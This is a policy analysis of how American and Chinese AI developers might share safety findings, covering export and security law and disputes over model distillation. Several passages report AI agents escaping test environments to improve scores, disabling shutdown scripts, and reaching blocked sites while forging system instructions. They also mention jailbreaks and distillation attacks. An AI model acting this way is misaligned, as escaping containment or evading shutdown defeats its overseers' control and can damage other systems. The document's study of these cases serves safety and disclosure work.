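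| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include elicitation techniques, but these add little compared with direct efforts to improve models | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons or cyberattack skills contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a shared benchmark gives little opening; access to a model gives more, though abuse would probably not go entirely unnoticed |

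Protocols carry the least risk of strengthening a rival because the partners only write down what they already know. With verification, they can decide in advance what each side will see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Similarly, two developers could verify the amount of computing power used in a training run without looking at how either trained its model. Limiting what each side sees is harder if inspectors have to enter a data centre, where they would also see its chips and security systems.

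The protocols include work companies could begin soon, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never reach the press. Developers could also write a common standard for protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft while each keeps its own defences secret, as countries have done with cryptography for years.

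But protocols are more exposed to politics than the other areas. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used this requirement as cover to impose telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, having largely pushed those standards through themselves. They consider such misuse the exception, but an American company might still want to know who will own a joint standard before helping to write it.

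All sixteen ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of what rivals gained from sharing each kind of work. None of the 22 authors lists an affiliation with an AI company or a Chinese institution, and a Chinese panel might rate data-centre inspections as riskier than they do.

The ratings are also close together. No area rates above moderate on any risk, and evaluations rate only half a step worse than verification on three of the four. The ratings therefore support ranking the areas more than dividing them into safe and unsafe, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. Each area also covers a wide range of work. Infrastructure, for example, includes both sharing a general testing program such as *Inspect*, from the UK AI Safety Institute, and sharing a computing cluster, which is much riskier.

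The paper also does not assess how much each kind of cooperation would help. Protocols carry little risk because they transfer no new knowledge, but for the same reason a developer may learn little from them.

### One biology test, three things to share

To test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might have its specialists write questions about difficult steps, grade the model's answers and compare the score with a threshold. A competitor in the rival country might ask for the method, the pass or fail result, or the questions.

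The method for testing whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge covers how specialists choose subjects, who grades the answers, how the team checks that the model did not see the questions during training, and which score triggers extra safeguards. None of this teaches a model any biology, so sharing it does little to advance AI capabilities. It does help a rival notice danger, which the developer wants. The developer must leave out unpublished elicitation techniques, which could improve the rival's model, and any hint of which biological steps worry its government most. A hostile partner could do little with the rest, although it could use it to prepare a model that only looks harmless.

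A pass or fail result on a test of weapons knowledge cannot improve anyone's model. Sharing a pass does little harm, but a competitor learns little from it unless it knows the method and can check the claim. Sharing a fail is riskier because it identifies a model with useful knowledge about weapons. A rival government may take an interest, and a terrorist group that hears of it would know which model to try to jailbreak. If the model is open-weight and already public, the group could download it, and the developer could not recall the copies. It would usually make more sense to share a fail privately and before release, when there is still time to act on it.

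Sharing the questions is risky in all four ways. A good set contains specialist knowledge that a hostile partner could use directly, because it shows which steps are hard and, with the answers attached, how to get past them. Anyone trying to build a model that is good at weapons work could also use the questions to measure progress, which could advance a rival and, if the attempt succeeded, the frontier as well. If the questions got into training data, models could score well from memory and the test would stop working for everyone. Export and security laws may also restrict sharing the questions.

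Competitors might still be able to use each other's test questions without seeing them. Bucknall and colleagues refer to early proofs of concept for secure testing environments that keep test data private. What a developer can share also depends on what the test measures. For a test of whether a model makes false or biased claims, the developer could probably share the method, the result and the questions.

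The Californian developer could similarly describe the weakness in general terms and say which part of the test environment to restrict, while withholding the exact steps that got the model out. But this information is harder to separate than in biology, because a Chinese engineer may have to attempt the escape to check for the flaw properly, and a good engineer could perhaps work out the steps from the description. If a fix exists, the developer should probably send it with the warning.

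### Do both countries want the same tests?

A shared method is more useful if the recipient is worried about the same risk. In 2024, American and Chinese concerns about biological and chemical weapons only partly overlapped. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the question in American documents was how much a model adds to what a person could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese ministry think tank, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss chemicals might pass a content test but fail an American one, in which testers try to get past the refusal.

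Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics where such differences were small enough for useful talks. They labeled 430 passages in their 44 documents by the risk or approach to governing AI each discussed, then graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" that they partly agreed but had key differences, and "weak" that most showed different understandings or emphases.

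| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
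| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two countries agreed most on whether ordinary products work as they should. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend limiting talks on technical standards to commercial product safety and leaving tests for abilities relevant to national security to governments. They also suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing the origin of digital content, include Chinese companies or set up a separate track with them. Companies could do this themselves, and tracing content has little to do with weapons.

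The American side of the comparison is dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most prominent of them, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Only three documents came from American companies, compared with thirteen from Chinese companies, so the study is weak evidence of what American developers would agree to.

China's position has changed too. In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives prominence to such behaviour. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. Companies and research institutes helped draft it, according to the state news agency's release notice (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

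TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks are faults in the models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use AI, and include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure someone and automated cyberattacks. Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, along with the possibility that people lose control of AI.

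TC260's description of inherent risks includes models that disabled a shutdown script and models that broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to improve their scores. Those escapes closely resemble the Californian developer's problem. A Chinese engineer who received a method for testing agents for escape could now cite official guidance to justify using it.

The framework also shows why a warning may do less good in China. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety mechanisms, and open-weight models because users can remove those mechanisms and the developer can't repair every copy. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can fix a flaw once for all its users. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one, so a warning helps most before release.

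Other parts of the framework are unsuitable for joint work. It counts export controls by "individual countries" as an inherent risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, adds that the framework covers threats to the state's ideological security and that its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides. American developers are unlikely to help design a test for ideological security, but they can compare tests for agents without accepting the rest of the framework.

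In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) likewise identifies cyberattacks and runaway systems as the two large-scale risks getting attention in China. He thinks Chinese policymakers still worry more about political and social risks, and that Chinese companies believe AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Both accounts suggest that developers will find it easier to agree on what to test an agent for than on how urgent the test is.

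China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard, so a test method that Chinese developers adopt soon might influence a binding rule. One possible route is through industry bodies. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says these bodies can pass on incident notices and bring companies together to write standards, some of which may become national ones. He was speaking of Chinese companies and did not suggest a role for foreign ones.

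The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 attempt by scientists to agree on a research agenda, divided safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The four risks suggest that rivals should start with monitoring. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can jointly evaluate the systems that supervise a model without the same risks as evaluating the model directly. Research on building systems includes techniques like RLHF, so it probably does the most to advance capabilities as a side effect. Assessing risks has the same problems as the biology test.

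The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes Tse, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on frontier AI safety. The main American developers therefore have an indirect connection to a research agenda that leading Chinese scientists helped to set. But all contributors take part as individuals and cannot commit their organisations to share anything. The Consensus is also not fully independent support for Bucknall and colleagues, because Sören Mindermann is one of its lead writers and a co-author of their paper.

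### What a company would add

Bucknall and colleagues write for researchers and governments, and the risks they consider are mostly those facing a state that wants to protect its lead and its secrets. A company would have additional worries, which could change which work it shares first.

Trade secrets are one concern. A government cares whether knowledge reaches China, but developers also compete with companies in their own country, as Anthropic does with OpenAI and DeepSeek does with Alibaba. A test method that is harmless to national security may still reveal how a developer trains its models or what it plans to release next. A developer willing to share the method with a foreign competitor may prefer to publish it, so that no single competitor gets an advantage over the others. Publication would suit a biology method but not the steps for breaking out of a test environment.

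Liability could make a company hesitate to share even harmless information. A written warning about its own model is proof that the company knew of a flaw on a certain date, so a lawyer may advise waiting until there is a fix. If a competitor relies on a shared test and someone is later hurt, the company that supplied the test may have to defend it. That company would also have to work out its position under two sets of rules, and Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap on liability. Joint testing adds the danger that a model escapes from a shared test environment and attacks somebody else's systems. The four risks don't cover this because they concern what a human partner might do, so the partners will need to agree beforehand on who would pay for the damage.

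Sharing test results can affect a company's reputation in either country. A developer that reports a failed test can look less safe than a competitor that never ran one. In China, foreign test results have also become political. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator accuses some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. A Chinese developer that accepts an American result may seem to confirm such a report. It would be safer for the American company to send the method and let the Chinese developer run the test and keep the result. However, a good result in a common test could help either company sell abroad.

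A company that considers these worries might rank the four areas differently. Protocols would still come first, since they are cheap and mostly public. But verification could rank below evaluations, because it may open data centres and training records, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, to inspection. The company would also bear much of the cost of verification, while governments would get much of the benefit. Sharing test methods would cost it less, especially those it already planned to publish.

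## What do export and security laws let a company share?

American export law restricts private sharing much more than publication. A company that posts a test method on its website usually needs no permission, but it may need a government licence to email the same method to a Chinese competitor if the method is unpublished. Chinese rules on software flaws instead favour private reports to the product's developer and the state, and limit what the finder may publish. A company that finds a dangerous flaw will usually want to tell a few people privately, and if it has staff or competitors in both countries, it has to consider both sets of rules.

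### Is a warning subject to American export controls?

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says they cover items in the United States and items of American origin anywhere (§ 734.3). "Items" includes technology, which § 772.1 defines as information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair something. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR. Even when the EAR apply, a company may not need a licence, because the requirement depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

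Suppose the Californian developer's lawyer has a draft warning to Chinese competitors. A sentence saying that models have escaped from a common type of test environment is probably not "technology" under the EAR, since nobody could build or repair anything with it. Instructions for fixing the flaw look more like repair information. Sending a fix with the warning is therefore safer, but it also makes the EAR more likely to apply.

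The lawyer would next look for an exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule. Technology is outside the EAR once a company has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, organisers of open conferences or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends the work to become public. A professor in Beijing who reviews the paper for a journal clearly qualifies, but a DeepSeek engineer who receives an advance copy as a courtesy may not.

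The exclusion for fundamental research, in § 734.8, covers results that researchers intend to publish, in fields where people ordinarily share results broadly. It can apply to a company's research, but once the company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. The regulation allows a short delay to protect patents, and a sponsor may check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. It has no explicit provision for a delay to give competitors time to fix a flaw. If the Californian developer holds its paper back for six weeks for that reason, the finding may be subject to the EAR during that time, when a private warning would help most.

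### Huawei and the standards exception

US export rules have a separate exclusion for work on technical standards because of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei was active in the bodies that write 5G standards, where engineers from competing companies discuss unpublished proposals, and American companies were unsure what their employees could legally say in front of Huawei's. Reuters reported in 2020 that engineers at some of these companies had stopped engaging with Huawei on standards. As a result, a listing meant to restrict Huawei gave it a stronger voice in those meetings.

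Commerce needed several attempts to fix this. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, lists a temporary licence from May 2019 for some 5G standards work with Huawei and a June 2020 rule that let companies release certain low-level technology and software to Huawei for international standards. Commerce issued another rule in 2022. According to WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*, companies that commented found the definitions of "standards" and "standards organizations" confusing, so Commerce dropped both definitions in July 2024.

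The current text, § 734.10(b), takes qualifying technology and software out of the EAR altogether, even when a company on the Entity List is in the room. It sets two conditions:

- The material must be low-level: either the control list does not mention it, or the list controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons. Certain cryptographic and space-related material also qualifies.
- The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

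The exclusion covers developing a standard, applying it and checking whether products conform to it. The law firm Seyfarth notes that it also covers work after publication, such as events where companies test their products together. American and Chinese developers therefore probably wouldn't need a licence to write a common test for whether agents escape from their test environments, or to compare how they apply it. Microsoft, Google and Meta announced their security standards project with three Chinese companies seven weeks after the 2024 rule took effect. The project is the sort of work the rule was meant to protect, though nothing shows that the rule prompted it.

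However, the Californian developer can't call its warning a standard. The regulation requires a standard to set rules "for common and repeated use", and an urgent message about one flaw does not do that.

### What kind of item is it?

If no exclusion applies, the lawyer has to check whether the Commerce Control List covers the finding. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and a company can usually send it to China without a licence unless the recipient or intended use is restricted. Most safety procedures and test results would probably be EAR99.

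The steps for breaking out of a test environment are a harder case. Entry 4E001.c controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which includes software that defeats a computer's protective measures. The regulations list sandboxing (running a program in isolation) as one such measure. A note to the entry exempts vulnerability disclosure, meaning communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw. A private report to a developer whose own test environment has the flaw seems to qualify for this exemption. But the finding remains subject to the EAR even when the note exempts it from that entry, so the recipient's identity still matters.

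A biology test needs separate care because the EAR also restrict what Americans, wherever they are, may do to support chemical or biological weapons (§§ 734.5 and 744.6). A lawyer would therefore examine the questions and answers much more closely than a description of the developer's grading method.

The developer might also consider sending the model itself so that a Chinese team could reproduce the failure. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights of certain closed models (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*), under a new entry, 4E091. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). On 19 November 2026 a new rule on advanced chips formally removed 4E091 and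 a provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Older copies of the regulations still show both.

Even after the removal, unpublished American weights probably remain subject to the EAR, so sending them to a company on the Entity List would require a licence. Few developers would share their weights with a competitor anyway.

### Who receives it?

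In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries to the Entity List. The department said Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Exporters now need a licence to send Zhipu anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 material, and BIS's default is to refuse.

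Zhipu, the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul, therefore became one of the hardest for an American signatory to warn. The listing still allows American engineers to meet Zhipu's staff, send them published papers and work with them on a standard that will be public. But they need a licence to share unpublished technology, even ordinary technology that an unlisted Chinese company could receive without one.

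The Entity List restricts what a listed company can receive more than what it can supply. Global Times (2026), citing Zhipu, reports that Amazon Web Services made GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, generally available to its cloud customers in October 2026. Amazon can sell access to this model even though Zhipu is on the list, but if Amazon's engineers find a flaw while running it, they may need a licence to send Zhipu a detailed private fix.

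A legally separate subsidiary has not normally been subject to Entity List restrictions just because its parent was. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed owners with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which together reach the threshold. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule through 10 January 2027, to match the trade truce with China. If the suspension then ends, an American company that lawfully sent a test to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary in December 2026 could need a licence to send the next version in late January.

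If a company sends American technology through a go-between in Singapore, the lawyer still has to ask the same questions about the final recipient, because the EAR treat a transfer from one foreign country to another as a re-export (§ 734.14).

### Employees, data and money

A developer can also export technology without sending anything abroad. Under § 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Discussing the technology or showing it on a screen can count as a release. The rule doesn't apply to releases to permanent residents of the United States. It adds little restriction to safety work that uses EAR99 material, because material that could go to an unlisted company in China can normally also go to a Chinese engineer in California. But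 if a safety test exposes chip designs or other controlled technology, the developer may need a licence for some of its own staff.

Other American laws bear on particular kinds of sharing:

- Treasury sanctions apply to named people and organisations, so the lawyer checks the recipient against a second list.
- The Justice Department's bulk data rule (28 CFR Part 202), in force since April 2025, restricts transactions that give Chinese companies or people access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 100,000 for some combinations of identifiers, and removing names does not exempt the data. A short warning is unaffected, but a developer should not hand over chat logs full of users' medical questions to show how a model failed.
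- The Treasury's outbound investment rules (31 CFR Part 850) cover certain investments and joint ventures in Chinese AI. Exchanging findings is not an investment, though setting up a jointly owned testing company might be.

Competition law is a separate matter. Some developers also ban users in China under their terms of service, even where export rules would allow the developers to serve them.

### The late-2026 measures on chips and DeepSeek

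The November 2026 chip rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A modest safety test would use far less, but the limit applies to all the computing the data centre provides to such companies, so a joint test in a busy data centre could be part of a total that exceeds it.

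BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or content, because these do not pose the same threat to national security. Its summary mentions no exemption for safety tests. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. This licence requirement makes it harder to set up a shared testing cluster in a neutral country. The rule does not stop two developers from running the same test separately on computers they already have.

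The federal order against DeepSeek, which the Department of Homeland Security issued on 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, restricts government use. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' tools built on them, and must remove both from their systems. The department is concerned, among other things, that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China and that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type.

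The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not ban private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, so an American developer can still download a DeepSeek model and test it for flaws. However, The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that federal contractors with the relevant contract clauses may not use DeepSeek products in work for civilian agencies, and must report any they discover within three business days. A contractor that tests DeepSeek models for a civilian agency may therefore need an exception, even if its job is to find the security flaws that worry the department.

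### What does Chinese law allow?

China's 2021 Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities restrict what Chinese companies and laboratories in China may share about vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Someone who finds one in another company's product may tell that company, but may not publish it before there is a fix unless the authorities have assessed an early release. The finder also may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider.

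If a Chinese developer had discovered the escape method first, the rules would let it report the weakness to an American company whose software contained it. But if the weakness were in the Chinese developer's own test environment, an American competitor would not be the provider, and warning it privately could break the rules. It is unclear which case applies when both companies have the same weakness in different products. It is also unclear whether the rules cover a model that merely ignores its safety training, since they were written for ordinary hardware and software.

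In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Telling the foundation was a normal way to get the flaw fixed, but other Chinese companies could conclude that it is risky to tell a foreign organisation before the ministry.

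More recently, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) set up a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, which it said listed only flaws that were already public. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, reports that the ledger later disappeared from Z.ai's website. The company now says on the site that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville concludes that the government can end such disclosure at will. His reading is reasonable, but he cites no order to remove the ledger, and Z.ai may have acted out of caution. The ledger also listed flaws that the model had found in software, so it is weaker evidence of whether Z.ai could publish failures of the model itself.

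China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules likewise require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Colville points out that neither those rules nor any comprehensive American federal law requires companies to tell the public.

Several other Chinese laws could affect a safety exchange:

- The Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and related data, and applies when a Chinese organisation or citizen provides controlled items to a foreigner. A separate catalogue restricts exports of some AI technologies, including certain kinds of speech and text processing.
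- The Data Security Law requires a government assessment before a company exports "important data". Exports of personal data can also require one, depending on the amount and how sensitive it is.
- The state secrets law, revised in 2024, and the counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, use broad terms. An engineer may not know in advance whether details of a model that a state body uses are sensitive.

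In April 2025 China also banned exports of dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has suspended the ban for two more months from 10 November, so it could return in the same week as the American Affiliates Rule.

Face-to-face meetings can be difficult too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The guidance was informal, so it is hard to tell how strongly it still applies. Concordia AI's staff visited OpenAI in October 2026, but they do not build frontier models and probably know fewer secrets than a DeepSeek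 engineer.

Chinese developers have still published some of their failures. Colville found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had reported agents using network access from their test environments to look for answers elsewhere. DeepSeek wrote that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub through other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. An engineer in California could learn a lot from this without contacting DeepSeek privately. But a technical paper usually comes out after the event, and the developer chooses what goes into it.

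### One flaw, two offices

An American multinational's research laboratory in Beijing might find that a certain sequence of requests makes a Chinese open-weight model help with cyberattacks that it normally refuses to discuss. The company could report this privately to the model's developer, publish it, or take it to a standards body.

| Route | American rules | Chinese rules | Practical value |
|---|---|---|---|
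| Private report | No licence if the finding is not subject to the EAR; otherwise, the recipient matters | The laboratory may tell the model's developer, but perhaps not its own head office | Fast, and gives attackers no help |
| Publication | Once public, the finding is generally outside the EAR | May have to wait for a fix | Reaches everyone who runs a copy, including attackers |
| Standards body | Outside the EAR if the material is low-level and the standard will be public | Participants must leave out undisclosed vulnerabilities and protected data | Slow, but can produce a test that catches similar flaws in other models |

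The private report should probably come from Beijing. If the laboratory's staff found the flaw themselves, using the published model and their own methods, the report may contain no American technology. The laboratory could then send it even to Zhipu.

If they used an unpublished testing tool from headquarters, the report could contain American technology. Under the EAR, a small share of such content does not count, normally up to 25 per cent of the value for technology going to China, but the company must file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this rule (§ 734.4). A warning would be hard to value. The laboratory should also check which chips it uses, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the EAR.

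The laboratory might be free to tell a Chinese developer about the flaw but not its own colleagues in America. Headquarters is a foreign organisation under the 2021 provisions and did not make the model, so if the provisions cover this kind of flaw, the laboratory should not send headquarters the details before they are public.

Because the model is open-weight, headquarters can also have its team in the United States download it, look for the flaw independently and publish what it finds. The team would have to start without the details from Beijing, or the company would be disguising a transfer that Chinese law may forbid. If Zhipu developed the model, publication is also the easiest way for the American team to get its findings to Zhipu without a licence.

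The company should let Beijing report the flaw first, then publish a general description and a test once the developer has a fix, rather than publish the exact requests immediately. The company could later propose the test as a standard. Nobody would have to wait for the governments' incident channel. But if the flaw counts as a vulnerability, the developer would have to tell the Chinese ministry, so the company should not send anything it would mind the Chinese government reading.

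### What lawful sharing do companies avoid?

Microsoft has faced this kind of problem since it opened Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had left researchers in China out of the small teams with early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Microsoft said the lab also limited work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and did not hire or work with people from universities linked to China's military. Researchers at the lab's Vancouver outpost could use OpenAI's systems and computing power more freely.

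Some of these restrictions may be a sensible response to export law, while others seem to reflect politics, reputation or OpenAI's wish to protect its model. Microsoft did not say which rule required which restriction. Keeping the Beijing researchers away from the model before its release protected it, but also prevented them from helping to test it for problems in Chinese. A company that restricts what it shares with its own employees is unlikely to share more with a competitor.

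The Huawei episode is better evidence that legal uncertainty can stop useful sharing. Standards work ends in publication, so at least some of what American engineers withheld was probably lawful to share. BIS effectively acknowledged that worry about the rules was part of the problem when it explained its 2024 rule, saying it did not want export controls and "associated compliance concerns" to continue to impede American participation. But the companies that complained wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to overstate the problem, and the evidence does not show how many meetings they missed or how much lawful information they withheld.

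Recent events give lawyers more reason for caution. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November rule a significant exception to that advice. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some remote access by Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises that claim as retroactive. Companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly are now supposed to consider reporting themselves. A lawyer who has just dealt with this may advise against sending even a harmless safety report if its legal status depends on an informal reading of the rules.

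There is little evidence that legal caution stops companies from sharing AI safety information. Companies do not publish the warnings that their lawyers stopped, and a company that sends nothing may not want to help a rival. Commercial dealings also continue under the same laws. Amazon offers Zhipu's model, and Global Times reports that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, announced new projects in October, including OpenAI's Open Responses and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which provides isolated environments for running agents. Companies seem willing to pay for legal advice when they expect to gain customers or useful software, which they do not gain by warning a competitor.

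Developers could reduce the uncertainty before an emergency. Any company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transfer needs a licence (§ 734.6), and the regulations give BIS 30 days to reply (§ 750.2). That is too slow for a flaw that attackers may find next week, so a group of American developers could submit a sample warning now, with a general description, a test and a fix. They could ask which parts they may send privately to a listed Chinese company and which to an unlisted one.

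## How has the dispute over copied models affected cooperation?

Even if the Commerce Department told the Californian developer that it could legally warn DeepSeek, the developer might not want to. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all accuse DeepSeek of distillation, or training its models on the outputs of American ones. Because of this dispute, American developers now also use their main channel for sharing safety information to defend themselves against Chinese developers. The dispute has also made it harder for a Chinese company to get the access it would need to test an American model.

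### How copying works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write practice problems with solutions, spell out its reasoning so that the weaker model learns the method as well as the answer, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. None of this requires the stronger model's weights, so a developer can keep them completely secure and still lose some of their value.

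Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. The dispute is about companies that distil other developers' models without permission.

Such copying is hard to recognise from a single request. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business customer might send such a prompt. According to Anthropic, the copying became apparent because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

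But an insurer that uses a model to summarise claims all day also sends a huge number of similar requests. Copiers can hide among such customers by going through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated traffic. Often no single company can see the whole pattern. For example, when customers use Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon's cloud, Amazon promises not to show Anthropic their prompts or the model's answers.

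A safety tester can look even more like a copier than the insurer does. A team testing whether a model deceives its users might write 1,000 scenarios, word each in five ways and run every version ten times, because the answers vary. That makes 50,000 repetitive exchanges about one narrow behaviour. The team would also try jailbreaks and ask the model to write out its reasoning, which might reveal an intention to deceive. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of asking for written-out reasoning too, to train on it. Although the tester has a different aim, its transcripts could also be used to train a copy.

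Anthropic found that those copying its models most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it now checks applicants to these programmes more strictly. Some honest researchers will presumably find it harder to get access.

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), American security agencies advise companies to give suspected copiers poorer answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. Companies should inform safety researchers of such changes. But this countermeasure makes mistakes worse, because a tester mistaken for a copier will unknowingly examine a weakened model and may conclude that the real one can't do something dangerous when it can.

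### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). The Forum has no Chinese members.

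The Forum began by alerting researchers at member companies when another member published something relevant, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. In March 2025, after about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public that all members had agreed to share unpublished information too. The agreement is voluntary, open only to members, and covers three kinds of information:

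- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they do it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

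The Californian developer's flaw would probably count as a vulnerability, so if the developer is a member, it already has a way to warn five American competitors. It has no equivalent way to warn the Chinese ones.

A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no numbers and described no flaw that a member had fixed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much the sharing has achieved. Still, the agreement suggests that fierce competitors will tell each other about flaws once their lawyers have settled the terms.

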